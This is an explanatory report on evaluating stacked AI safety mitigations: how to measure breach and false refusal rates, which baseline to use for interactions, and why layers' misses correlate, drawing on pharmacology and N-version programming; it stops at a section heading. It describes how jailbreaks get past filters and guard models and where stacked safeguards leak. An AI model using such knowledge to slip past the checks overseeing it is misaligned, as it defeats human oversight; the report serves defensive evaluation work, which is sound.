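# Testing layered AI safety mitigations for non-additive and antagonistic interactions

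## What does it mean for two safety mitigations to interact?

A safety mitigation is a measure meant to reduce a risk from an AI system. Some mitigations are built into the model, such as training that makes a chatbot refuse requests for weapon designs. Others operate outside it, such as a filter that screens each request before it reaches the model. Companies that run large AI systems usually combine several mitigations into a stack of layers, and they tend to argue that each added layer makes the system safer.

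Two layers interact when one works better or worse because the other is present. An interaction can improve protection, but it can also leave a system with less protection than you would expect from testing each layer separately, and in bad cases with less than a single layer would have given.

### Defense in depth

Stacking safeguards is called defense in depth, and the practice is much older than AI. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of nuclear power, where operators need reliable plants but also surveillance and emergency plans in case a plant fails. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, defines the term as multiple layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain in place. It compares this to controlling infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing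 together reduce infections that none of them stops alone. Defense in depth is usually pictured as a row of Swiss cheese slices, where an accident happens only if holes in every slice line up.

Developers stack safety mitigations because no single layer is good enough. In late 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

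The case for stacking layers rests on multiplying their miss probabilities. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through the whole stack with probability $m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots$, which shrinks quickly as layers are added. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, and nine of the layers add no protection. The individual scores are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot tell from them which case applies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

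Besides independence, which gets most of the attention, the multiplication assumes that each $m_i$, measured by testing that layer alone, still holds once the other layers are in place. A filter that misses 10% of attacks on its own might miss 30% after another layer has rewritten the prompts. Testing the filter alone, however carefully, would not reveal this interaction.

### Kinds of mitigation

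The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups mitigations mostly by purpose: limiting what a model can do, aligning how it behaves, detecting misuse and intervening, and controlling access. Grouping them by what they act on is more useful for studying interactions, because that determines how one mitigation can interfere with another.

Some mitigations change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its output. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, reward refusals, train the model against known attacks, or try to remove specific knowledge afterwards (unlearning). These methods all affect the same weights, so a later round of training can undo part of what an earlier round achieved.

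A second group changes the model's input or the way it generates text, without changing the weights. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested two of these as part of a seven-layer stack. One was a fixed system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text) that primes the model to refuse. The other made several copies of each request with some characters swapped, ran the model on all of them, and took a vote. Layers like these change the text that other layers process.

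Some layers only block requests or answers and pass on everything else unchanged. They include input and output filters, guard models (separate language models that classify requests or answers against a policy) and probes (small classifiers that run on the model's internal activations). On a fixed list of prompts, adding one of these layers cannot turn a failed attack into a successful one. It can still do harm indirectly, for instance if its refusals show an attacker what to rephrase.

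The remaining group, human and access controls, includes identity checks, tiered access, sandboxes that limit what an AI agent can reach, and staff who review flagged conversations. People adjust to the tools around them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated system more than it deserves. A reviewer may well read less carefully when a good filter has already screened the conversations.

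Deployed stacks combine these groups. In describing its preparations for releasing its Astra model in 2026, OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of threats. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training, and offline monitoring for its Claude models.

### Breach rate and false refusal rate

Evaluators measure how well a layer works with the breach rate, the share of harmful attempts that succeed. Many papers call this the attack success rate. An evaluator runs a list of harmful requests through the system, usually disguised by a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safeguards), and a person or another model grades the answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a small open model, Vicuna-7B, with 100 harmful requests in three runs. The breach rate was 74% with no defense and 3% with a guard model.

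A breach rate depends on the attack as much as on the defense. One filter in the same study, which screened for improbable strings of text, blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-optimized suffix but none of the hundred attacks written in fluent sentences. Two breach rates are therefore comparable only if the evaluator held the attack method, the requests and the grading constant. If the attacker adapts to each defense, the attacker must also be allowed comparable effort against each one.

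A system that refuses every request has a breach rate of zero but is useless, so evaluators also measure the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that detection systems tuned to catch more misuse tend to refuse more harmless requests. Developers sometimes accept this deliberately. Anthropic gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than those on its other models, meaning that they block more harmless or low-risk requests as a precaution. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related "fallbacks", in which the system switches to a less capable model, by about 85% in the company's tests. A fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but it also makes the system less useful for harmless requests.

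Mitigations can interact in their effects on either rate. For example, a cautious system prompt might make an ordinary model refuse only a few more harmless requests, but make a model that training has already made overcautious refuse many more.

### The four-cell table

To find out whether mitigations A and B interact, an evaluator needs to measure the breach rate with neither, with A only, with B only, and with both. Medical researchers use the same layout for trials of two treatments. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write the four rates as $p_{00}$, $p_{10}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{11}$, where the first digit shows whether patients received treatment A and the second whether they received treatment B.

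The numbers below are invented. Suppose A is refusal training and B is a layer that rewrites every request in plainer words before the model receives it.

| Breach rate | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60% ($p_{00}$) | 40% ($p_{01}$) |
| With A | 30% ($p_{10}$) | 35% ($p_{11}$) |

Without B, refusal training lowers the breach rate from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 percentage points. With B, it lowers the rate from 40% to 35%, a drop of 5 points. The interaction is this 25-point change in A's effect. One possible reason is that rewriting breaks up the tricks in a jailbreak, which helps an untrained model, but also removes the suspicious phrasing that the trained model had learned to refuse.

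Walter and Belo give the general formula for effects measured as differences:

$$p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

Here that is 35 − 30 − 40 + 60 = 25. Starting from B gives the same answer, since B lowers the breach rate by 20 points alone and raises it by 5 when added to A. The interaction is a property of the pair, so the formula cannot identify one mitigation as its cause. Because a higher breach rate is worse, a positive result means the pair protects less than the sum of the two separate reductions.

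All four cells are necessary. Testing each layer alone would miss the 35% result for the full stack. If a developer compares only the full stack with the bare model, they may reasonably be pleased with the fall from 60% to 35%, but they won't learn that removing B would make the system safer. Industry guidance recommends testing controls both singly and in combination, but a developer could follow it without filling in the whole table.

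Suppose the breach rate with both mitigations had been 20%. Refusal training would then halve the breach rate with or without B, which looks like no interaction in relative terms. But its effect in percentage points would still shrink, from 30 without B to 20 with it. As Walter and Belo point out, the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. An evaluator therefore has to say which scale applies, which amounts to choosing a baseline model, the rule for what a combination should achieve if its parts do not interact.

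### The possible outcomes

The first three cells stay fixed while the fourth varies. A alone leaves half of the breaches and B alone leaves two thirds, so under the proportional rule, which serves as the baseline, the two together should leave one third of the original 60%, or 20%.

| Breach rate with both | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 12% | Better than expected |
| 20% | As expected |
| 25% | Worse than expected, still better than either alone |
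| 30% | No better than the best single layer |
| 35% | Worse than the best single layer |
| 65% | Worse than no mitigation |

Any result above 20% is antagonism, meaning the combination does worse than the stated baseline predicts. Results above 30% are also reversals, in which the combination does worse than its best single member or worse than no mitigation at all. At 25%, layer B helps less than predicted but is still worth keeping if its false refusals are tolerable. At 30%, it has drawbacks and adds no measured protection, although it might be worth keeping as a backup against attacks missing from the test. At 35%, the developer should probably remove it.

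Antagonism also depends on the baseline, unlike reversal, where 35% is worse than 30% under any rule. If the rule simply added the two reductions, the expected rate would be 10%, and the 12% result would be slightly worse than expected instead of better.

Pharmacologists have a similar scale for drugs. *When more is less* (Beppler, Tekin and colleagues, 2017) calls a combination synergistic, additive or antagonistic according to whether its effect is greater than, equal to or less than the separate effects predict. It uses "suppressive" for extreme antagonism, in which bacteria grow better under two drugs than under one of them alone. Other papers define the categories differently. *Effect of IL-27, Teriflunomide and Retinoic Acid and Their Combinations*, a laboratory study of immune cells, records "absence of an interaction" when a pair does exactly as well as its stronger member. By that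 definition, two safety layers would show no interaction if the second contributed nothing.

Beppler and colleagues tested 14 antibiotics on three strains of bacteria and found suppression, where adding a drug weakens the combined effect, in 5% of two-drug combinations and 17% of three-drug combinations. In 97% of the suppressive three-drug cases, the trio worked better than each drug alone but worse than one of the pairs within it, so comparing it only with single drugs would have missed the problem. There is no reason to expect the same percentages from AI safeguards, but a stack of three or more layers likewise has to be checked against smaller stacks as well as single layers.

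### Side effects and shared failures

Two mitigations interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Interactions are easy to confuse with side effects and failure correlations. A side effect is a change that one mitigation, acting alone, causes in a risk it was not aimed at. A failure correlation is the tendency of two layers to miss the same cases.

Side effects, failure correlations and interactions require different data, and only an interaction requires all four cells. A side effect requires two, the other risk with the mitigation and without it. For a failure correlation, the evaluator needs a case-by-case record of what each layer missed, and can collect it without running the layers together.

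The literature does not consistently distinguish interactions from side effects. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of machine-learning defenses, uses "unintended interactions" for cases where a defense against one risk raises or lowers another risk, which this report calls a side effect. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such defenses, uses the term the same way. Its example is adversarial training, which hardens a model against manipulated inputs but can make it leak more about its training data. *Amulet* reserves "conflicts" for defenses that, when combined, become less effective or make the model less useful.

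### Why order can matter

The four-cell table has a single cell for "both", which is enough only when there is one way to apply the two mitigations together. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) points out that the order is fixed when defenses act at different stages, since training comes before deployment and an input filter runs before an output filter.

Within a stage, the developer can choose the order of the mitigations. A runtime layer that rewrites the prompt changes the input to every later layer, so a filter placed after it checks different text than the same filter placed before it. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that the same seven components in another order are "a different system", and that measurements from one order do not transfer to the other.

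Defenses applied during training also have an order. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defenses to the same model one after the other. One defense was DPO, which trains a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. Another was RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal representations of chosen content, here to protect privacy. On a small Llama model, applying RMU after DPO undid 31% of DPO's safety improvement. Applying DPO after RMU slightly strengthened RMU's privacy protection, by about 6% of the original gain. These figures come from one training run per combination and concern two different risks, so they do not settle which order leaves the model safer overall. An evaluator would need to measure both risks in both finished models, which adds a fifth cell to the table because "A then B" and "B then A" are separate conditions.

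## What should a combination achieve if its parts do not interact?

A baseline model predicts how well a combination would perform if its parts did not interact. A combination is antagonistic if it does worse than this prediction and synergistic if it does better. The common baselines differ so much that the same set of breach rates can count as antagonism under one and synergy under another.

Suppose harmful requests breach a system 80% of the time with no mitigation ($p_{00}$), 40% with A alone ($p_{10}$), 40% with B alone ($p_{01}$) and 15% with both ($p_{11}$). Four baselines give different predictions for the breach rate with both.

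| Baseline | Rule | Predicted rate | Verdict on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The two reductions add | 0% | Antagonism |
| Log-odds | The two changes in odds multiply | 10% | Antagonism |
| Bliss independence | The surviving fractions multiply | 20% | Synergy |
| Highest single agent | The pair equals its better member | 40% | Synergy |

### The additive baseline

A alone removes 40 percentage points and so does B. If the reductions add, the pair should remove 80 points and leave nothing:

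$$p_{10} + p_{01} - p_{00} = 0.40 + 0.40 - 0.80 = 0$$

The rule comes from factorial statistics. Analysis of variance, a standard way of splitting an outcome into the contributions of several factors, treats any departure from the sum of the factors' separate effects as an interaction. Foucquier and Guedj (2015) call the rule response additivity in *Analysis of drug combinations*. They object that it assumes a linear relation between dose and effect, which most drugs don't have.

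For layers that only block, using the additive baseline amounts to assuming that A and B never stop the same attack. Two filters cannot beat this baseline on a fixed list of prompts, because any overlap leaves the second filter less to catch. Filters can therefore never show synergy by this measure, and almost every pair will look antagonistic. The baseline can also give an impossible breach rate. If each mitigation had cut the rate to 30%, the prediction for the pair would have been −20%.

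### Bliss independence

*The toxicity of poisons applied jointly* (Bliss, 1939) sorts mixtures of poisons into three types. In the simplest type, the poisons act independently and in different ways. The toxicity of the mixture then follows from the toxicity of each poison alone and from how strongly susceptibility to one is correlated with susceptibility to the other. If there is no correlation, the second poison kills the same share of the first poison's survivors as of any other group, so the fraction that survives the mixture is the product of the fractions that would survive each poison alone.

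In a safety test, the survivors are the harmful requests that still succeed. A leaves half of the original breaches (0.40 out of 0.80) and so does B, so the pair should leave a quarter of them:

$$p_{00} \times \frac{p_{10}}{p_{00}} \times \frac{p_{01}}{p_{00}} = \frac{p_{10}\,p_{01}}{p_{00}} = \frac{0.40 \times 0.40}{0.80} = 0.20$$

Defense in depth relies on this multiplication, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "the arithmetic of independence". The calculation assumes that B stops the same share of attacks whether or not A has already removed some of them. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed guardrail framework for generative AI, calls this independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models or policy categories tend to fail together.

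The division by $p_{00}$ is easy to forget. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each hold tumor growth to 40% of its untreated level and together should hold it to 16%. Those percentages are already relative to the untreated level, whereas the 40% in the safety example is a raw breach rate. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.40 in the safety example would credit both A and B with the 20% of attacks that fail without either layer. Two layers that do nothing would each show a breach rate of 80%, and the raw product would predict 64% for the pair instead of 80%.

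Alotaibi and Ahmed use the raw product to test whether two defended systems fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. This is different from testing whether the pair matches the Bliss prediction, so an evaluator who reports a "multiplicative" baseline should say which product they used.

### The highest single agent

The modern Bliss formula is a special case of the original, which allowed for animals that are susceptible to both poisons. As *Drug Combinations* presents it, with $E_A$ and $E_B$ as the fractions that each agent affects, A as the stronger agent and $r$ as the correlation between the two susceptibilities, the combined effect is

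$$E_A + E_B\,(1 - E_A)(1 - r)$$

Here A and B each stop half of the breaches, so the predicted breach rate is 20% × (1 + $r$). When $r$ is 0, the rate is 20%, as in the modern formula. When $r$ is 1, every attack that gets past A also gets past B, so B adds nothing and the rate stays at 40%.

The prediction with $r$ at 1 is the highest-single-agent baseline, under which the pair does exactly as well as its better member:

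$$\min(p_{10},\, p_{01}) = 0.40$$

Pharmacologists also call this baseline Gaddum's non-interaction, according to Foucquier and Guedj, who take the name from Berenbaum's 1989 review of synergy. They warn that beating the baseline is weak evidence of synergy, because it shows only that the pair is better than either member alone.

Doing worse than this baseline is much more informative. *SAGE* proves that if an attack must get past every layer, its chance of doing so is no higher than its chance of getting past any one of them. Two filters tested on the same prompts should therefore produce a combined result between the additive prediction and the highest single agent, here between 0% and 40%. A result above 40% would mean that one layer is changing what the other layer, or the model, does.

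A rate between 20% and 40% is harder to interpret. If a developer runs the same deterministic filter twice, the second copy catches nothing new, so the rate stays at 40%. This counts as antagonism under the Bliss baseline, even though neither copy has weakened the other. Pharmacologists use a similar thought experiment, the sham combination of a drug with itself, which Foucquier and Guedj take from a 1995 review by Greco, Bravo and Parsons. In their illustration, one dose has 25% of the maximum effect and a double dose has 91%. The additive rule predicts 50% for two doses and Bliss predicts about 44%, so the drug appears synergistic with itself. Loewe additivity, a baseline built from dose-response curves, avoids this result but requires testing each mitigation at several strengths.

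### The log-odds baseline

The odds of a breach are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, $o = p/(1-p)$. A breach rate of 80% means odds of 4, and a rate of 40% means odds of two thirds. Each mitigation alone therefore divides the odds by 6. If these changes multiply, the pair should divide them by 36:

$$\frac{o_{10}\,o_{01}}{o_{00}} = \frac{(2/3)(2/3)}{4} = \frac{1}{9}$$

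Odds of 1 to 9 correspond to a breach rate of 10%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, which gives the baseline its name.

This baseline comes from logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, report that this approach has become the most common way to assess interaction in epidemiology, and they suspect convenience is the main reason. Standard software prints the result automatically, the model never predicts a probability below 0 or above 1, and some study designs can only estimate odds ratios.

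The log-odds baseline suits AI mitigations that act on the same underlying tendency. For example, refusal training and a cautious system prompt might each raise a model's log-odds of refusing by a fixed amount, regardless of where it started. This is still an assumption, but it is more natural for two measures that act on one model than for two separate filters.

When breaches are rare, the choice between log-odds and Bliss hardly matters. If the breach rate is 8% with no mitigation and 4% with either mitigation alone, both predict about 2% for the pair. The predictions differ more when breach rates are high. If the rate is 95% with no mitigation and 85% with either alone, Bliss predicts 76%, the additive rule predicts 75%, and the log-odds baseline predicts 63%. Logistic regression uses the log-odds baseline, so an evaluator who relies on it at high breach rates is setting a demanding standard,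 perhaps without noticing.

### Removable and crossover interactions

These disagreements are an example of a general problem that Loftus (1978) described for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. In an experiment, people might recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and the chance of a correct answer might fall further in one condition than in the other. This does not by itself show that people forget faster in that condition, because the chance of a correct answer is only an indicator of the quality of the stored information, and the curve that links the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible rising curves. Two preserved the interaction, one removed it, and one reversed it, so that the condition with the larger drop in correct answers had the slower forgetting.

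An interaction is removable if some change of scale that keeps the order of the results makes it vanish. The interaction in the running example is removable, and the scale that removes it is a realistic one. Suppose the evaluator lets an attacker try each request many times and records a breach if any try succeeds. If successes occur independently, at an average of $\lambda$ per request, the breach rate is

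$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

A breach rate of 80% then corresponds to an average of 1.61 successful tries per request, 40% to 0.51, and 15% to 0.16. A and B each cut the average to 32% of its original value when used alone, and together they cut it to 10%, which is 32% of 32%. Two evaluators could therefore reach different verdicts from the same data, because the pair matches the Bliss prediction almost exactly when they count successful tries but shows synergy under Bliss when they count breached requests.

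Crossover interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. In a crossover, adding a mitigation lowers the breach rate in one condition and raises it in the other. The rewriting layer in the earlier table did this, lowering the rate from 60% to 40% without refusal training and raising it from 30% to 35% with it. No change of scale that keeps the results in order can turn a rise into a fall. When two mitigations each help alone but do worse together than the better one does alone, the interaction is always a crossover, so the choice of scale can't explain the result, though sampling error still might.

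With only two settings per mitigation, a crossover is the only kind of interaction that no rescaling can remove. Experiments with more settings can reveal others. Loftus gives a table with three levels of each factor that contains no crossover, yet no rescaling removes the interaction.

Scale can also affect conclusions about a single mitigation. A two-by-two experiment yields three effects, one for each factor and one for their interaction. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) argues that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the running example, the smallest is the interaction. In the rewriting example, it is the average effect of the rewriting layer. That average looks like a benefit in percentage points, but it could look like a harm on a scale that gave enough weight to differences between low breach rates. The developer would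 do better to ignore the average and ask what the layer does in the stack that will run.

### Which scale suits which decision

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about which scale to use to measure interaction, because the choice can change whom they would help first. In lung cancer data used by VanderWeele and Knol, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers not exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. If the effects added, the risk with both would be 1.51%, so the interaction is strongly positive on the additive scale. It is negative on the multiplicative scale, because asbestos multiplies the risk by about 6.1 among non-smokers and only 4.7 among smokers.

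Suppose a city can afford to remove asbestos from some homes but not all. Removal would prevent about 36 cases per thousand smokers and about 6 per thousand non-smokers, so smokers should come first, even though the ratios suggest starting with non-smokers. VanderWeele and Knol favor the additive scale for decisions like this one, as do the STROBE guidelines on reporting observational studies. According to *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020), the guidelines describe a consensus for using absolute risks in public health and clinical decisions.

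An AI developer faces the same kind of choice when a mitigation is scarce. Suppose mitigation B is a team of human reviewers who can cover only one of two products, one of which already has mitigation A. The team would prevent 400 breaches per thousand attacks on the product without A, and 250 on the product with it. The relative reduction is larger on the product with A, where the team would cut the breach rate by almost two thirds, compared with half on the other. If the products face equally many attacks and a breach does equal harm in both, the team should cover the product without A.

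One argument for ratios is that relative effects may carry over better from one population to another than absolute effects do. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 medical meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier trials), in which results varied significantly between trials in 47% of cases when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios, although this gap could merely reflect statistical power. If AI mitigations behaved the same way, knowing that a filter halves the breach rate would help predict its effect on a new attack more than knowing that it cuts the rate by 40 percentage points. This may not hold, because a filter's performance can change sharply with the attack.

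A developer who only wants to know whether to keep a layer can avoid the dispute by comparing the stack's breach rate with and without that layer and counting the false refusals the layer causes. Neither measurement requires a baseline for how the layers would perform without interacting. Meng and colleagues similarly judge sequences of trained-in defenses by whether a later defense preserves, strengthens or weakens the protection from an earlier one. Crossovers matter most here, because they affect the decision even when resources are unlimited. In a breast cancer trial that VanderWeele and Knol describe, most groups of patients did better with the drug tamoxifen, but patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors did better without it, so a larger supply would not have been a reason to give it to them.

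A developer who uses separate tests to predict how a combination will perform needs a baseline. If the developer multiplies miss rates in a safety argument, the baseline is Bliss independence, and a measured miss rate above its prediction means the developer has overstated the protection. If an evaluator fits a logistic regression across many attacks and models, the log-odds baseline is already built in, and the evaluator should convert the results back into absolute rates before anyone acts on them. Epidemiologists often skip this step. In a review of 75 studies that VanderWeele and Knol cite, 61% assessed whether effects differed between groups, but only one reported an additive measure.

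### Choosing the baseline before seeing the data

At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, researchers tried to settle a long dispute in pharmacology over baselines. They agreed that no single model was best, and that anyone claiming synergy or antagonism should name the model used, as in "Bliss synergy". *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) describes this as a partial success, because researchers could still choose their baseline and tended to favor one that predicted a weaker combination, which made synergy easier to find.

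AI evaluators are also tempted to pick the baseline that suits them. Given the 15% result, a developer could truthfully report that the layers reinforce each other, and a critic using a different baseline could just as truthfully report that they undermine each other. Naming the baseline lets readers check either claim, but only choosing it before the test prevents evaluators from picking one to fit the result. The evaluator should also fix the number of tries per request in advance and state a separate expectation for false refusals. If A and B each independently refuse 10% of harmless requests, users should get answers to 81% of them, so a false refusal rate of 19% would not indicate an interaction. Publishing all four rates lets readers apply a different baseline if they prefer one.

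Pharmacologists disagree about whether knowledge of how the drugs work should guide the choice between Bliss independence and Loewe additivity. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* traces Bliss to drugs that act on different targets and Loewe to drugs that share one. Tang and colleagues argue that neither model necessarily reflects how a combination works, and would use both only to find pairs worth investigating. AI evaluators have one advantage over pharmacologists, because they usually know whether a layer only blocks text or also changes it. For two filters, they can use this knowledge to rule out some results in advance.

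Tang and colleagues also propose treating non-interaction as a range. A pair counts as non-interacting if it performs better than its better member but worse than both the Bliss and the Loewe predictions. Using Bliss alone, the range in the running example would be 20% to 40%. This suits safety layers fairly well, because two layers that catch many of the same attacks can produce any result in that range without weakening each other. But a layer that weakens its partner could produce the same result, and an evaluator cannot distinguish the two cases from the four breach rates alone.

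## If two layers miss the same cases, are they undermining each other?

Two layers that miss the same cases are not necessarily undermining each other. The stack protects less than it would if they missed cases independently, but each layer may still work as well with the other present as without it.

Suppose an evaluator runs two filters over the same 300 attacks, and each filter misses 60 (20%). If the filters failed independently, 12 attacks (4%) would get past both. Instead 36 do, which is three times the prediction and counts as antagonism under the Bliss baseline. This overlap doesn't show that the filters affect each other, because the evaluator would have found the same 36 shared misses by running them on different days and different computers and comparing the results afterwards.

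### The joint miss rate

If two layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same cases, the share that both miss is

$$p_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $\varphi$ (phi) is the correlation between the two layers' misses, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. It is zero if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula holds however the layers work, because the covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes is always $p_{\text{both}} - p_1 p_2$, and $\varphi$ is that covariance divided by the square root in the formula. For the two filters, the square root is 0.16, so a joint miss rate of 12% gives a $\varphi$ of 0.5.

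Alotaibi and Ahmed, who use this formula for jailbreak defenses, point out that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of stacking but doesn't eliminate it. The second filter still cuts the number of successful attacks from 60 to 36. If the filters were independent, it would cut the number to 12, so the correlation halves the reduction.

A low $\varphi$ can be misleading when the miss rates differ. If one layer misses 5% of cases and the other misses 50%, they cannot have a $\varphi$ of 1, because most of the second layer's misses have no counterpart in the first. With $p_1$ as the smaller rate, the maximum is

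$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

which here is 0.23. An evaluator might take that for weak correlation, but it means that the weaker layer catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

Two layers' failures can be correlated because a single event disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability of such an event, $q_{cc}$, from the probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ that the two barriers fail independently when it does not occur. The probability that both fail is $q_{cc} + (1-q_{cc})\,q_1 q_2$. If each barrier fails independently one time in a thousand, both fail one time in a million. Adding a common cause that occurs one time in ten thousand makes joint failure about a hundred times more likely. In an AI stack, the common cause could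 be a server outage that takes down two guard models, if the system lets requests through when a guard doesn't respond.

### Why blocking alone cannot cause a reversal

However strong the correlation, a pair of layers cannot do worse than its better member if the layers only block and both see the same fixed input. An attack gets past both layers only if it gets past A, so the attacks that both miss are a subset of the attacks that A misses. They are also a subset of the attacks that B misses. Therefore

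$$p_{\text{both}} \le \min(p_1, p_2)$$

The same argument works for any number of layers. The two filters in the example can share at most 60 misses. If they share all 60, the second filter adds no protection against these attacks, but it does not help any of them succeed.

The proof requires that a block by any one layer stops the attack, that each layer gives the same verdict whether or not the other is present, and that adding a layer does not change the attacks or the text being inspected. A true reversal means at least one of these conditions has failed.

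Training that changes the model's weights can break these conditions, and so can a layer that rewrites the prompt or alters how the model generates text. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn that their formula, which assumes the layers examine the same input in parallel, may not describe layers deployed in sequence. Filters can also break the conditions indirectly, by revealing information to an attacker through their refusals or by affecting human reviewers.

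An apparent reversal can also be due to chance. If the model answers every prompt again for each condition, its answers will vary, and two filters together might miss 62 attacks when the better one alone missed 60. The evaluator can remove this source of noise by saving one set of answers and running every output filter on it.

### Why difficulty makes independent parts fail together

The 36 shared misses in the example could arise because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose 100 of the 300 attacks are hard. Each filter catches all 200 easy attacks and misses 60% of the hard ones, and the filters' misses among the hard attacks are independent. Both filters then miss 36 of the hard attacks (60% of 60% of 100). If you know an attack's difficulty, one filter's result gives no information about the other's. If you don't, learning that A missed the attack lets you infer that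 it is hard, which raises the chance that B also missed it from 20% to 60%.

Software researchers analyzed this problem in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a system compares the outputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people have started experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce.

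Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could each write the program. They defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of these programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If you pick two programs independently, the chance that both fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

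$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programs that share no code, authors or discussions will therefore fail together, on average, more often than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

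Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin has an even chance of tails, but the chance that both land tails is 0.26 instead of 0.25. The difference can be far larger when failures are concentrated in a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which no program fails on 99% of inputs and many programs fail on a few of the rest. An average program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, both would fail together 0.00336% of the time, but in the example they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

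Eckhardt and Lee also show that redundancy can increase failures when a system follows a majority vote. Suppose three AI judges vote on whether to block an attack, and each judge misses 60% of a hard class of attacks. Even if their misses within that class are independent, the majority will miss about 65%. The minimum bound does not apply because one judge's vote to block is not enough to stop the attack. A developer might still choose voting to reduce false refusals, but should check how voting performs on the hardest attacks.

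#### The experiment with 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of independence. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version then ran on the same million randomly generated inputs.

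Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, so chance could not explain the difference.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. In one case, programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by examining the angle between them. If they do, the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. The mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

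Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model supposes. They also offer another explanation, that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. The experiment is strong evidence against independence for this program, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Littlewood and colleagues report that redundancy still helped, since systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions.

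#### Different methods can have different hard cases

Layers need not find the same cases difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

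The covariance can be negative, so two methods can in theory share fewer misses than they would if they were independent. If filter B's 100 hard attacks were all easy for filter A, the two filters would share no misses.

Designers of AI safeguards sometimes appeal to this kind of diversity. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defense for government chatbots, has seven layers that draw on fields ranging from network security to computational biology. Its designers calculate that 0.045% of attacks would get through if the layers failed independently, which they call an idealized best case. They argue that the correlation between failures should be low because the layers examine different features of the input. Littlewood and Miller's model gives some support to this strategy, but several different features can all fail to reveal the same attack, so the layers have to be tested on the same cases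 to find out how far their misses overlap.

### How much five AI safeguards overlap

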